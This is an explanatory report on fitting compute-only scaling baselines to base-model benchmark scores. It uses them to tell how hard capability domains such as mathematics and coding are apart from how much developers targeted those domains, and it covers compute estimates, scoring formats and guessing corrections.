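# Using base models and training compute to measure how hard capability domains are

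## What a compute-only baseline is and what it is for

A compute-only baseline is a curve that relates language models' scores in a domain, such as mathematics or programming, to the amount of arithmetic done in their general training. It is fitted only to models whose developers did not train them with that domain in mind. Its purpose is to distinguish between two explanations for why artificial intelligence has progressed faster in some domains than in others. Those domains may be easier for models to learn, or developers may have worked harder on them.

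Several groups have documented the unevenness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capabilities improved especially in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a recent speed-up in four measures of progress (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026) and found one in three of them, which lean heavily on programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration in the fourth, which draws on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A change there would have been hard to detect, however, because there was only about one year of earlier data.

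Mathematics scores may rise faster than scores elsewhere because mathematics is easier or because it got more attention, and these causes are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that laboratories deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, and that a computer can check answers there automatically, which makes both subjects well suited to training by trial and reward. Checkability is therefore a property of the domain and also the reason the effort went there. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which tracks leaderboard scores over time, leans towards effort as the explanation. It finds that scores on several mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose quickly towards their maximum, and suggests that developers optimise against a benchmark once it becomes popular. That may well be right, but easy problems would produce the same curve. A chart of scores against dates cannot show which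 cause is responsible, because everything else changes over time too.

The baseline replaces the date with training compute and, as far as possible, holds the effort at zero.

### Base models and the compute that went into them

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large, varied body of text. Post-training is everything after that: supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much of the domain-specific effort goes into post-training, and its gains differ between domains, so a baseline built on finished products would include the effects of that effort.

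Even a base model can reflect such effort, because developers sometimes put task data into pretraining too, as *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) points out. A suitable model is "untargeted", meaning that its developers used no data or design choices aimed at the domain under test, though this is a matter of degree.

The horizontal axis of the baseline is pretraining compute, C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The usual estimate is

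C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Take Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

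6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOPs

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which covers 77 base models, lists the same figure. The larger Llama-2-70B was trained on the same number of tokens but has ten times the parameters, so it used ten times the compute.

### Why loss is smooth and accuracy is not

Loss measures how well a model has learned from pretraining. It is the average of −ln(q) over all tokens, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss falls very regularly as compute grows. Marin, an open model-building project, registered a forecast of the final loss before a run of 10^23 FLOPs, using a law fitted to smaller runs that together took 300 times less compute. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. Loss also falls regularly within particular subjects.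 In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with one recipe, 85 on each of three text collections, at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. They measured loss on the subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and it fell smoothly in every one.

Benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. If the probability a model gives the correct option rises from 5% to 20%, the loss reflects the whole improvement, but accuracy doesn't change until that option is more likely than each of the others.

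The bottom of the curve is therefore flat. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), accuracy on MMLU stays near 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, until pretraining loss falls below 2.2, and then it climbs. GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, follows a similar pattern. The top of the curve is also flat, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In between, models start to answer questions correctly in rough order of difficulty, and most questions are of middling difficulty, which gives the curve an S shape.

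The standard S-shaped curve is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Some researchers predict loss from compute, then use a sigmoid to predict accuracy from loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this two-step method as the traditional approach. Held and colleagues fitted the second step on their own models and found that it also predicted accuracy for three outside model families, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Other researchers predict accuracy directly from compute, as the baseline does.

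The S-curve is an approximation, and its form is not settled. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that a power law in the logarithm of accuracy fits well across 130 training runs and twelve benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes cases where performance falls as scale increases. No S-curve will fit those cases, so a domain measured with such a benchmark has no usable baseline.

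Where the S does fit, one transformation straightens it. The logit of an accuracy p is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An accuracy of 50% has a logit of 0, 90% has 2.20 and 95% has 2.94. Going from 90% to 95% is a gain of 0.75, nearly twice the 0.41 for going from 50% to 60%. That seems right, because going from 90% to 95% halves the remaining errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them. On multiple-choice tests, the accuracy first needs a correction for guessing, so that chance performance counts as 0. From here on, p is the corrected value.

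### Splitting a score into parts

With the logit in hand, the score of a model in domain d can be written as a sum:

logit score in d = intercept + slope × log10(C) + effect of targeting + error

Each domain has its own intercept and slope. The slope is the gain in logit for each tenfold increase in compute. The effect of targeting is whatever the developers' work on that domain added, before or after the end of pretraining, and the error includes noise and everything else. Because the effect of targeting is close to zero for untargeted base models, fitting the equation to them gives the intercept and slope, which make up the compute-only baseline. A targeted model's distance from this line estimates the effect of targeting, subject to the error.

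Both halves of the equation have precedents. Ruan and colleagues model the logit of a model's error rate as a linear function of log compute, with a separate intercept and slope for each model family. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come closest to the whole decomposition. They regress accuracy on log compute across 56 base models and add a term for whether a model was trained after November 2023, by which time developers had begun to report using knowledge of the test tasks in pretraining. They fit accuracy itself rather than a logit, with a line that is flat at chance level up to a threshold and slopes after it, but they too use a separate term to capture the part of the score that compute does not explain.

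The scores in the table come from Ruan and colleagues, and the slopes and midpoints are calculated from those scores. For example, the two Llama-2 models differ in compute by exactly a factor of ten, so the slope is the difference between their logits. The midpoint is the compute at which the line reaches a corrected accuracy of 50%. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday passage, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short working programs.

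| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Slope | Midpoint (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 77.7% | 87.3% | 0.73 | 5.5 × 10^21 |
| MMLU | 43.8% | 69.8% | 1.49 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| HumanEval | 12.8% | 29.9% | 1.07 | 5.3 × 10^24 |

A line fits any two points exactly, so we have no estimate of error for these figures, and the midpoints for HellaSwag and HumanEval lie outside the range of the data. These figures illustrate the method and are not measurements of the domains.

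Microsoft trained Phi-2 partly on synthetic text, using about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, roughly a quarter of the compute of Llama-2-7B. Extending the Llama line down to that compute gives a predicted HumanEval score of about 7%, but Phi-2 scored 49%. On the logit scale, that is 2.5 above the line, as much as the Llama models would gain from more than a hundredfold increase in compute. On HellaSwag, Phi-2 is only 0.24 above the line. A generally better training recipe would have raised both scores by similar amounts. The much larger gain on HumanEval is the pattern targeting would produce in this equation, though comparing one model with a line through two points gives only weak evidence of how much of the gain is due to targeting.

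The baseline still reflects how much ordinary text covers each subject, so a domain with plenty of text will look easier even if no developer targeted it. Held and colleagues found that across ten regional varieties of English, models improved faster with compute on those with more English-speaking internet users, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the text collection. The "intrinsic difficulty" measured by the intercept and slope is therefore that of a domain together with the text people have written about it.

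### Three meanings of "hard"

The fitted curve has more than one number in it, and a domain can be hard according to any of them.

A late midpoint means that models need a lot of compute to answer half the questions. HumanEval is hard in this way for the Llama-2 models, with a midpoint almost a thousand times HellaSwag's.

A shallow slope means that each tenfold increase in compute improves performance only a little. The order reverses when the benchmarks are ranked by slope, with HellaSwag having the shallowest in the table. Models do fairly well on HellaSwag early but improve slowly, while on HumanEval they start out poorly and improve faster.

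A low ceiling means that accuracy levels off short of 100%, however much compute goes in. The reason may be dull, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous questions, or it may be that the task needs something that pretraining on text does not supply. To allow for a ceiling u and a guessing rate g, the curve becomes

p_raw = g + (u − g) × σ(intercept + slope × log10(C))

Versions of this curve are common. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a shifted and scaled sigmoid to each benchmark, using loss instead of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a saturating sigmoid in log compute for the scores attainable after post-training.

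These properties need not go together, because they have different causes. The midpoint depends on how much a model must learn before its answers start to come out right. The slope depends partly on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, since scores rise over a narrower range of compute when the questions are about equally hard. Held and colleagues found a gap in level that shrank with compute. Among their models trained on openly licensed text, loss on humanities questions was 29% worse than on science and technology questions at 10^18 FLOPs, but within 5% at 10^20. Tests of only the small models would have made the humanities look hard. The regional Englishes showed the opposite pattern. Nigerian and Singaporean English started within one point of each other, but by 10^20 FLOPs their gaps to US English were about 5% and 2%, respectively.

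The same split appears in finished products. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, compares domains by the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. That length was 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, but it was growing at a similar rate. Self-driving was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR plotted these trends against release dates, so they still reflect both how hard each domain is and how much effort went into it.

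A shallow slope and a low ceiling are also easy to confuse. The HellaSwag slope of 0.73 assumes that a perfect score is possible. If flawed questions capped the benchmark at 90%, the same two Llama scores would give a slope of 1.69, steeper than the one for MMLU. Falcon-180B, a base model from another developer with 4.5 times the compute of Llama-2-70B, scored 88.9%. At that compute, the line without a cap predicts 91.6% and the line with one predicts 89.1%. The score fits the capped line better, but Falcon's recipe was different, and that alone might explain the shortfall. Telling a shallow slope from a low ceiling requires models close to the top of the curve, and in the harder domains there may be no untargeted model near it.

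### The steps of the procedure

1. Choose base models at many scales, as little targeted at the domain as possible, and estimate the pretraining compute of each.
2. Score them on every domain with methods that still register differences among weak models.
3. Fit logit accuracy against log compute within each model family.
4. Combine the families in one regression.
5. Correct for task data hidden in pretraining.
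6. Compare midpoints, slopes and ceilings across domains.
7. Place post-trained models against the baseline and measure how far above it they sit.

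## Choosing base models and estimating their training compute

The baseline can use a model ladder, which is a set of base models that one team trains with a single recipe at several scales. It can also use the many base models that developers have already released for other purposes.

### One ladder or many families

A ladder holds nearly everything except scale fixed, which matters because the training recipe affects the scaling curve. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) note in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, that the training setup, the optimisation method and the choice of equation can each change the fitted law and therefore a study's conclusions. However, ladders cover a limited range. Training one is expensive, so the models are small, and the result describes how performance changes with compute for only one mixture of training text. Held and colleagues dealt with the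 mixture problem by training on three text collections, but their largest models used only 10^20 FLOPs. Marin hosts those checkpoints publicly, so anyone can score them on a new domain.

Released models provide far more data points. Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing evaluation results and added 2,000 of their own. But training recipes change along with scale. If the larger models are also newer, and newer models were trained on more mathematics and code, fitting one line to all of them attributes part of the effect of that training data to compute. This makes the slope too steep in the domains that developers targeted most.

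It makes sense to take the slope from a ladder where its scores allow, and to use released families to check whether that slope holds under other recipes and at larger scales. But few ladders are available. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) studied five model families, only one of which was a ladder with a single data recipe. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) analyses three other ladders, from Apple, Meta and DeepMind. Apple's covers models from 17 million to 17 billion parameters, with losses and benchmark scores. Meta's comes from the development of Llama 3 and has 133 runs at ten levels of compute up to 10^22 FLOPs. DeepMind's comes from its work on the Chinchilla model. The public data for the Meta and DeepMind ladders are only loss figures digitised from charts, so they can't be used to see how the models would score on a new test.

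### The Delphi ladder

Delphi, which Marin built for research on scaling, is the only true ladder in the study by van Adrichem and colleagues. Will Held and the Marin community describe it in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026).

According to *Meta Models* (2026), 81 of the original suite's 88 runs fall into seven compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs. For each budget, Marin trained models of different sizes, giving smaller ones more tokens so that they all used the same compute. The size with the lowest loss is "compute-optimal" for that budget. The other seven runs used more compute, with three at 10^21 FLOPs, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23.

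A ladder needs one model size per budget, which gives ten rungs. Van Adrichem and colleagues added two more, at 5.3 × 10^19 and 5.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, and trained models from three random seeds at every budget except the largest, where they used one. The resulting 34 models span twelve budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs and range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Comparing seeds shows how much of the difference between two rungs is due to chance, which can be a lot. Forecasts of GSM8K accuracy had about three times the error when the researchers used only the original seed at each budget.

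All the Delphi models use the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and share a data mixture. Marin lists the mixture's sources as Nemotron-CC (filtered web text), StarCoderData (source code) and ProofPile 2 (mathematical text). Delphi's developers included mathematics and code on purpose, so it is not strictly untargeted in either domain. But they used the same recipe at every scale, and a constant share of code should mostly raise the intercept of the coding curve, though it may change the slope too. Delphi's coding curve therefore describes models trained on a mixture that includes code. The mixture is also mostly English, so Delphi can't be used to compare languages.

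Even when all the models on a ladder share a recipe, they can differ in how often they repeat data. Small models train on fewer tokens, so they may see every document once, while the largest model goes through scarce sources several times. Models learn less from repeated text than from fresh text, so the slope would look too shallow in domains with little text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) corrects for this on its own ladder by shrinking the pool of data for the small runs, so that they repeat data as the final run will.

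### What the label "base" can hide

A model without post-training counts as "base" whatever went into its pretraining, and there are several ways for domain-specific work to get in.

Pretraining corpora can include instruction data, meaning examples of tasks together with good answers. For example, Dolma 1.7, an open pretraining corpus, contains Flan, a large collection of instruction data, as well as mathematics and code. *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how to choose training data, includes experiments that remove each of these in turn. A model trained on the full corpus has already been trained to answer benchmark-style questions before any post-training begins.

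In a late stage of pretraining, called mid-training, annealing or cooldown, developers lower the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. They often also switch to curated text rich in mathematics, code and worked answers. Some developers publish checkpoints from before and after this stage. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) used the version of MiniCPM5-2B with pretraining only, rather than the one that also had mid-training, and anyone fitting a baseline should do the same.

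Many models have no such clean break. Marin began training its 8-billion-parameter base model without a settled recipe and added new data and techniques as it went. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* list a trial that tested whether a deeper cooldown on that model would improve later supervised fine-tuning, which means the developers adjusted pretraining to suit post-training. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* similarly compares data mixes for continuing the training of Delphi models, and the resulting variants do not belong on the baseline.

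Targeting is hardest to spot in the choice of data mixture. Developers run ablations, training small models with and without a dataset and keeping whatever works better. Judging the results by general loss, as the Beam developers do when they fit loss against compute, favours no domain in particular, but judging them by benchmark scores tunes the mixture to the benchmark, even though no document in it looks like a test question. *DataDecide* finds that small runs can identify the better data with much less compute for MMLU and for ARC, a set of school science questions, than for HellaSwag. Mixtures chosen by benchmark scores therefore probably lean towards the benchmarks that give a clear signal in small runs.

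### Grading a model from its technical report

These questions cover most of what a technical report can reveal about targeting. The answers have to be graded separately for each domain.

1. Did the developers publish the corpus, or at least the share of each kind of text?
2. Did they add sources for the domain on purpose, or repeat them more often than others?
3. Does the pretraining data contain instructions, or questions with answers?
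4. Was there a late stage on curated data, and is a checkpoint from before it available?
5. Did another model write some of the text or act as a teacher?
6. Did benchmark scores in this domain decide the mixture?

Targeting is low if the domain appears only as part of general text, and moderate if developers added ordinary sources such as code repositories. It is high if they used substantial amounts of task-like data or a late stage aimed at the domain. A "yes" to the last question should raise the grade by a step. If the report doesn't cover this, the grade should be "unknown", because the developers may have targeted the domain without reporting it.

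| Family | Corpus published | Task-like data in pretraining | Late curated stage | Grade for mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes | A small set of generated mathematics questions | No | Moderate |
| Llama 2 | No | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| Qwen 1.5 | No | Yes, according to the report on its predecessor | Not reported | High |
| Olmo 3 | Yes | Yes, in the late stage | Yes | At least moderate before the late stage, high after it |

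EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained Pythia on the Pile, a public dataset that includes code from GitHub and computer-generated school mathematics problems. Pythia is the easiest of the four to audit, but its largest model has only 12 billion parameters.

Meta's report on Llama 2 gives no breakdown of the training data, but it does mention that Meta repeated the most factual sources more often. This counts as some targeting of factual knowledge, which is a reason to be careful with the Llama 2 MMLU figures in the previous section. It also shows why the grade depends on the domain.

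Alibaba released Qwen 1.5 without a full technical report, but its report on the first Qwen models describes adding instruction data to pretraining, and the company very likely continued to do so. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI documents a late training stage with mathematics, code and instruction data, and publishes checkpoints from before it. But the institute chose the main data mixture using small models scored on benchmark tasks, so benchmarks influenced even those earlier checkpoints.

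When a report doesn't describe a model's training data, text generated by the model can give some evidence about it. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) prompted base models with only a start-of-document marker and used a classifier to sort 5,000 to 10,000 generated texts from each model by type. For models with known training data, the share of web-like text in the output correlated at 0.92 with the share in the training data. Phi and SmolLM, two families trained partly on synthetic text, used more question words than other models, which suggests that their training data included questions and answers.

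### How much the recipe explains

That test was part of a larger study, the best evidence on how much these differences in recipe matter. Liu and colleagues assembled 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. All were trained from scratch and had a standard dense architecture and known parameter and token counts. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained a predictor that used only parameter and token counts, then added details of architecture and data wherever these reduced the error on held-out models. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the benchmarks. "Median guess" means predicting the median score for every model.

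| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | With architecture and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (five examples in prompt) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The additional facts reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. As the middle column shows, parameters and tokens remove about two-thirds of the error on HellaSwag and MMLU, but less than a third on HumanEval. Scale alone is a poor guide to a model's coding score, and one of the main reasons is the share of code in pretraining. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on tests of everyday language. Architecture mattered much less. After a correction for selective reporting, the largest average effect of any single choice was about 3 percentage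 points.

For the baseline, this suggests leaving differences between dense architectures in the error term and taking much more care over data. The survey doesn't prove that code share causes the HumanEval scores, since developers who include a lot of code may do other things to help coding. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained several 460-million-parameter models with different shares of code, and the results largely agreed with the survey. However, those models were tiny, and the survey has few models above 50 billion parameters.

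### Errors in the compute estimate

Even a well-documented model has no single true value of C. The largest Delphi model has 24.96 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*, so the 6ND formula gives 9.4 × 10^22 FLOPs, 6% below its nominal 10^23. *Ambiguous Fits* puts the top budget of the smaller runs at 3.64 × 10^20 FLOPs, 21% above Marin's label of 3 × 10^20. Such gaps can arise because the formula omits some operations, such as comparing tokens with one another, and counts some parameters that the model only looks up. A 21% error shifts a point by 0.08 on the log10 scale. With a slope of 1.5, that shift corresponds to about 3 percentage points in the middle of the curve.

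How the error varies across models matters more. If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the midpoint moves by that factor and the slope stays the same. Random errors flatten the slope: if estimates are typically off by a factor of two and the models are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of compute, the slope comes out about 11% too shallow. Errors that grow or shrink with model size also bias the slope, and adding more models or seeds won't fix that.

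Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active. Using the total would overstate its compute eightfold. Even with the right N, mixture-of-experts models tend to learn more from each FLOP than dense ones. A LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts the advantage at about threefold for a model that uses one-eighth of its parameters at a time. The simplest options are to leave these models out, as Liu and colleagues did, or to give them their own intercept.

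Developers often overtrain small models, meaning they train them on far more tokens than would be compute-optimal, because small models take less compute to run. Lin and colleagues list LFM2.5-2.6B, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens. Its training compute C is about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, two-thirds that of Llama-2-70B, which has 26 times as many parameters.

This tilts the line when a family uses the same number of tokens at every size. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 per parameter for the largest and more than 4,000 for the smallest, with 70 million parameters. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law, gives a rough idea of the cost:

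L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where L is the loss. According to this formula, a compute-optimal model could match the smallest Pythia with about a fifth of its compute, while the largest Pythia wastes less than 10%. Between the two, compute rises about 170-fold on paper but about 800-fold in useful terms. If accuracy depends only on loss, a slope fitted to the paper figures is about 30% too steep. Other researchers have since revised the constants, so the exact percentage shouldn't be taken too seriously. By the same formula, the two Llama 2 models in the previous section each waste between 10% and 15%, which leaves their slopes almost unchanged.

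Keeping tokens per parameter constant avoids the tilt, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fit can then barely separate the effects of tokens and parameters, because the two always rise in step. Such a ladder therefore gives little information about how an overtrained model should score. Delphi's smaller budgets do provide that information, because each includes several model sizes.

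**Distillation and synthetic data.** In distillation, a model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher has to process every training token, at a cost of about 2 FLOPs per parameter, and the student's C leaves this out. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the uncounted work is

(2 × 70) / (6 × 7) ≈ 3.3

times the student's own training compute. Writing synthetic text also costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so if the same 70-billion-parameter model wrote a tenth of the student's data, the missing compute would be about a third of C. Neither figure includes the cost of training the larger model in the first place.

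Lin and colleagues propose recording a model's history as a graph, in which datasets and models are points and each computation is a link that can be labeled with the compute it used. Researchers could use such records to add up the compute that went into a model's data. Few developers publish records this complete, and the total would still not show how much the student model learned from its teacher. For the baseline, it is better to treat distillation and synthetic data as forms of targeting than to try to correct C for them.

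### What is missing at the frontier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their leading 2026 models only after post-training, and publish neither the base checkpoints nor the training compute. We therefore can't use these models to fit the baseline, and comparing them with it requires guessing their compute, C. The LessWrong post's guess for the largest, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOPs, which is 13,000 times the compute of the largest Delphi model. With a slope of 1.5, a threefold error in that guess would produce an error of 0.7 on the logit scale. Extending the line so far adds further uncertainty.

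Open weights aren't always enough to work out a model's compute or targeting. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 both have public base checkpoints, but Lin and colleagues could list no token count for either and marked their training data as undisclosed. Olmo 3 7B's parameter and token counts are both available, and they put its compute at about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOPs. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from 2024, which is still about 34 times less than the guess for Mythos 5. Meta also gave extra weight to high-quality sources at the end of Llama's pretraining.

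## Scoring base models, including those that score near zero

The next step is to score each base model in every domain. This is awkward because a base model has only learned to continue text. Given only a question, it may write another question instead of answering, as if it were continuing a worksheet.

The usual remedy is few-shot prompting. The tester puts several solved examples before the question, all in the same layout, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in that layout. The model's parameters don't change, so it keeps nothing from the examples afterwards. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), an open standard for evaluating language models, uses five hand-picked examples per test and cites earlier work suggesting that using more than five makes little difference.

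### From output to score

There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice test. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability. In the completion format, the prompt doesn't list the options. The tester puts each option in turn after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their text.

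Completion scores need a correction because a longer answer has more tokens and so usually a lower probability. Testers can divide the log-probability by the number of characters. Alternatively, they can compare it with the probability of the same words without the question, which keeps "bathtub" from scoring higher than "whirlpool bath" just because it is more common. The choice of correction matters little. On each of ten tests, the correction that Gu and colleagues recommend scored within about a point of the best one.

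Scores depend heavily on whether models answer with letters or by completion. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of the ARC science questions, Gu and colleagues found that the weakest eight of their 15 base models scored close to chance with letters but above it with completion. The strongest, Llama-3-70B, did better with letters (93.7%) than with completion (69.0%). To answer with a letter, a model has to link a label to an option, a skill that models learn only after a good deal of training. One 7-billion-parameter OLMo model began to do this on MMLU after about 400 billion tokens, and before then only its completion score improved.

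The format can therefore change a slope. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for two Llama-2 models trained on the same number of tokens, each tested with 25 examples in the prompt. The table gives slopes calculated from those scores after correcting for guessing.

| Format | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 53.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 |
| Letters | 53.7% | 67.6% | 2.8 |

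The two models are close in compute, so each slope is rough, but changing the format alone doubles the slope. The format can also put models in the wrong order. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 26.9% on MMLU with letters. Pythia-1B, which was trained on less than a tenth as many tokens and is very unlikely to have learned more, scored 31.1% when Gu and colleagues tested it with completion.

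Gu and colleagues test every model in both formats and keep the better score. This is fair to each model but distorts a baseline, because weak models are then scored in one format and strong models in the other, and the switch steepens the fitted line. Using one format for all the models in a fit avoids this. Completion suits a series of small models of increasing size, although its scores level off for strong models and it doesn't work for questions with an option such as "none of the above".

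The effect of the format also differs between tests. Stronger models score higher with letters than with completion on MMLU, but about the same with either on HellaSwag. *Models Know Models Best* (2026), which compares the formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks, also treats the difference as dependent on the task. Testers usually score HellaSwag by completion and MMLU by letters, so the format may explain part of the large gap between the two tests' midpoints in the first section. Developers can also teach the letter format by including questions and answers in pretraining, so a model's ability to use it is a useful clue to hidden task training.

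For tests without answer options, the model writes out an answer and a program checks it. On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues take the first number after four hash signs, the marker that precedes the final answer in the benchmark's own solutions. They count a response without the marker as wrong, so a weak model can do the arithmetic correctly and still score zero. A more forgiving rule would probably help weak models most and make the slope shallower.

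Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests and count the problem as solved only if the program passes all of them. A program that is correct except for a misplaced bracket therefore gets the same score as one that is entirely wrong. The usual metric for HumanEval is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled program passes.

### Chance, noise and wrong answer keys

On multiple-choice tests, raw accuracy includes lucky guesses. The standard correction is

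Q' = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

where Q is the raw accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers on a test with four options and guesses the rest. It gets a quarter of the remaining 80% right by luck, so its raw accuracy is 40%. The formula recovers the original figure:

(0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, from a team at Apple, measures Q_random instead of assuming it. The team trained ten tiny models, each with less than 10^17 FLOPs, and averaged their scores. This makes sense for completion scoring because a model that knows nothing may still favour short options, which may be right more or less than a quarter of the time.

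Correcting for guessing magnifies noise near chance. On a four-option test, raw scores of 27% and 30% become 2.7% and 6.7%, which are 0.96 apart on the logit scale. A three-point difference due to luck can therefore look like the effect of several times more compute. A score below chance becomes negative after the correction, so its logit is undefined.

The Apple team leaves out runs that score less than 5 points above chance, because their scores vary too much. Near the cut-off, this rule keeps lucky runs and drops unlucky ones, which lifts the low end of the curve and makes the slope too shallow. Using the same compute cut-off for every model avoids this problem.

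The number of questions sets a limit on precision. With n questions and accuracy p, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 30% has a standard error of 3.6 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and its standard error is about 0.4 points. Sampling error alone could therefore give the HumanEval slope of 1.07 for the Llama-2 models in the first section a standard error of up to about 0.3, compared with about 0.04 for the MMLU slope. A difference in slope between coding and academic knowledge may be due only to the small number of coding problems.

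Asking each question many times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but the score still depends on which questions are on the test. It also varies between training runs, and accounting for that requires training with several seeds. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its models, describes adding questions to noisy benchmarks or dropping those benchmarks.

Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling, as the first section showed with HellaSwag. They matter most for strong models. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% adds 0.69 to the logit of a model that scores 90%, but only 0.11 to that of a model that scores 50%. To estimate the ceiling, a person has to check a sample of the questions that the best models get wrong.

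### The floor

On hard benchmarks, small models score so close to zero that there is no trend to fit. *OPEN-1B* reports that OLMo 2 1B solves 3.3% of GSM8K after training on 4 trillion tokens. On the Delphi ladder described in the previous section, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scores between 0.5% and 2% on the same test, and these scores don't clearly indicate how the larger models will score.

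Scores near zero do little to determine the shape of a fitted curve, so its predictions for larger models can be far off. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians. They then extended the curve to the version with 32 billion parameters. It predicted a score of nearly 100%, but the model scored about 12%.

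The floor is a particular problem for comparing domains because it is higher in some than in others. *Olmo 3* reports that small models perform at chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. The least targeted models give the least information in mathematics and code, where developers' effort is most in dispute.

### The dispute over sudden rises

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether models improve at a task while their scores are still near zero. The models they first argued about are now obsolete, but the disagreement still affects how to fit a baseline.

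*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored near zero on simple arithmetic until about 2 × 10^22 training FLOPs, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, models needed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to beat guessing.

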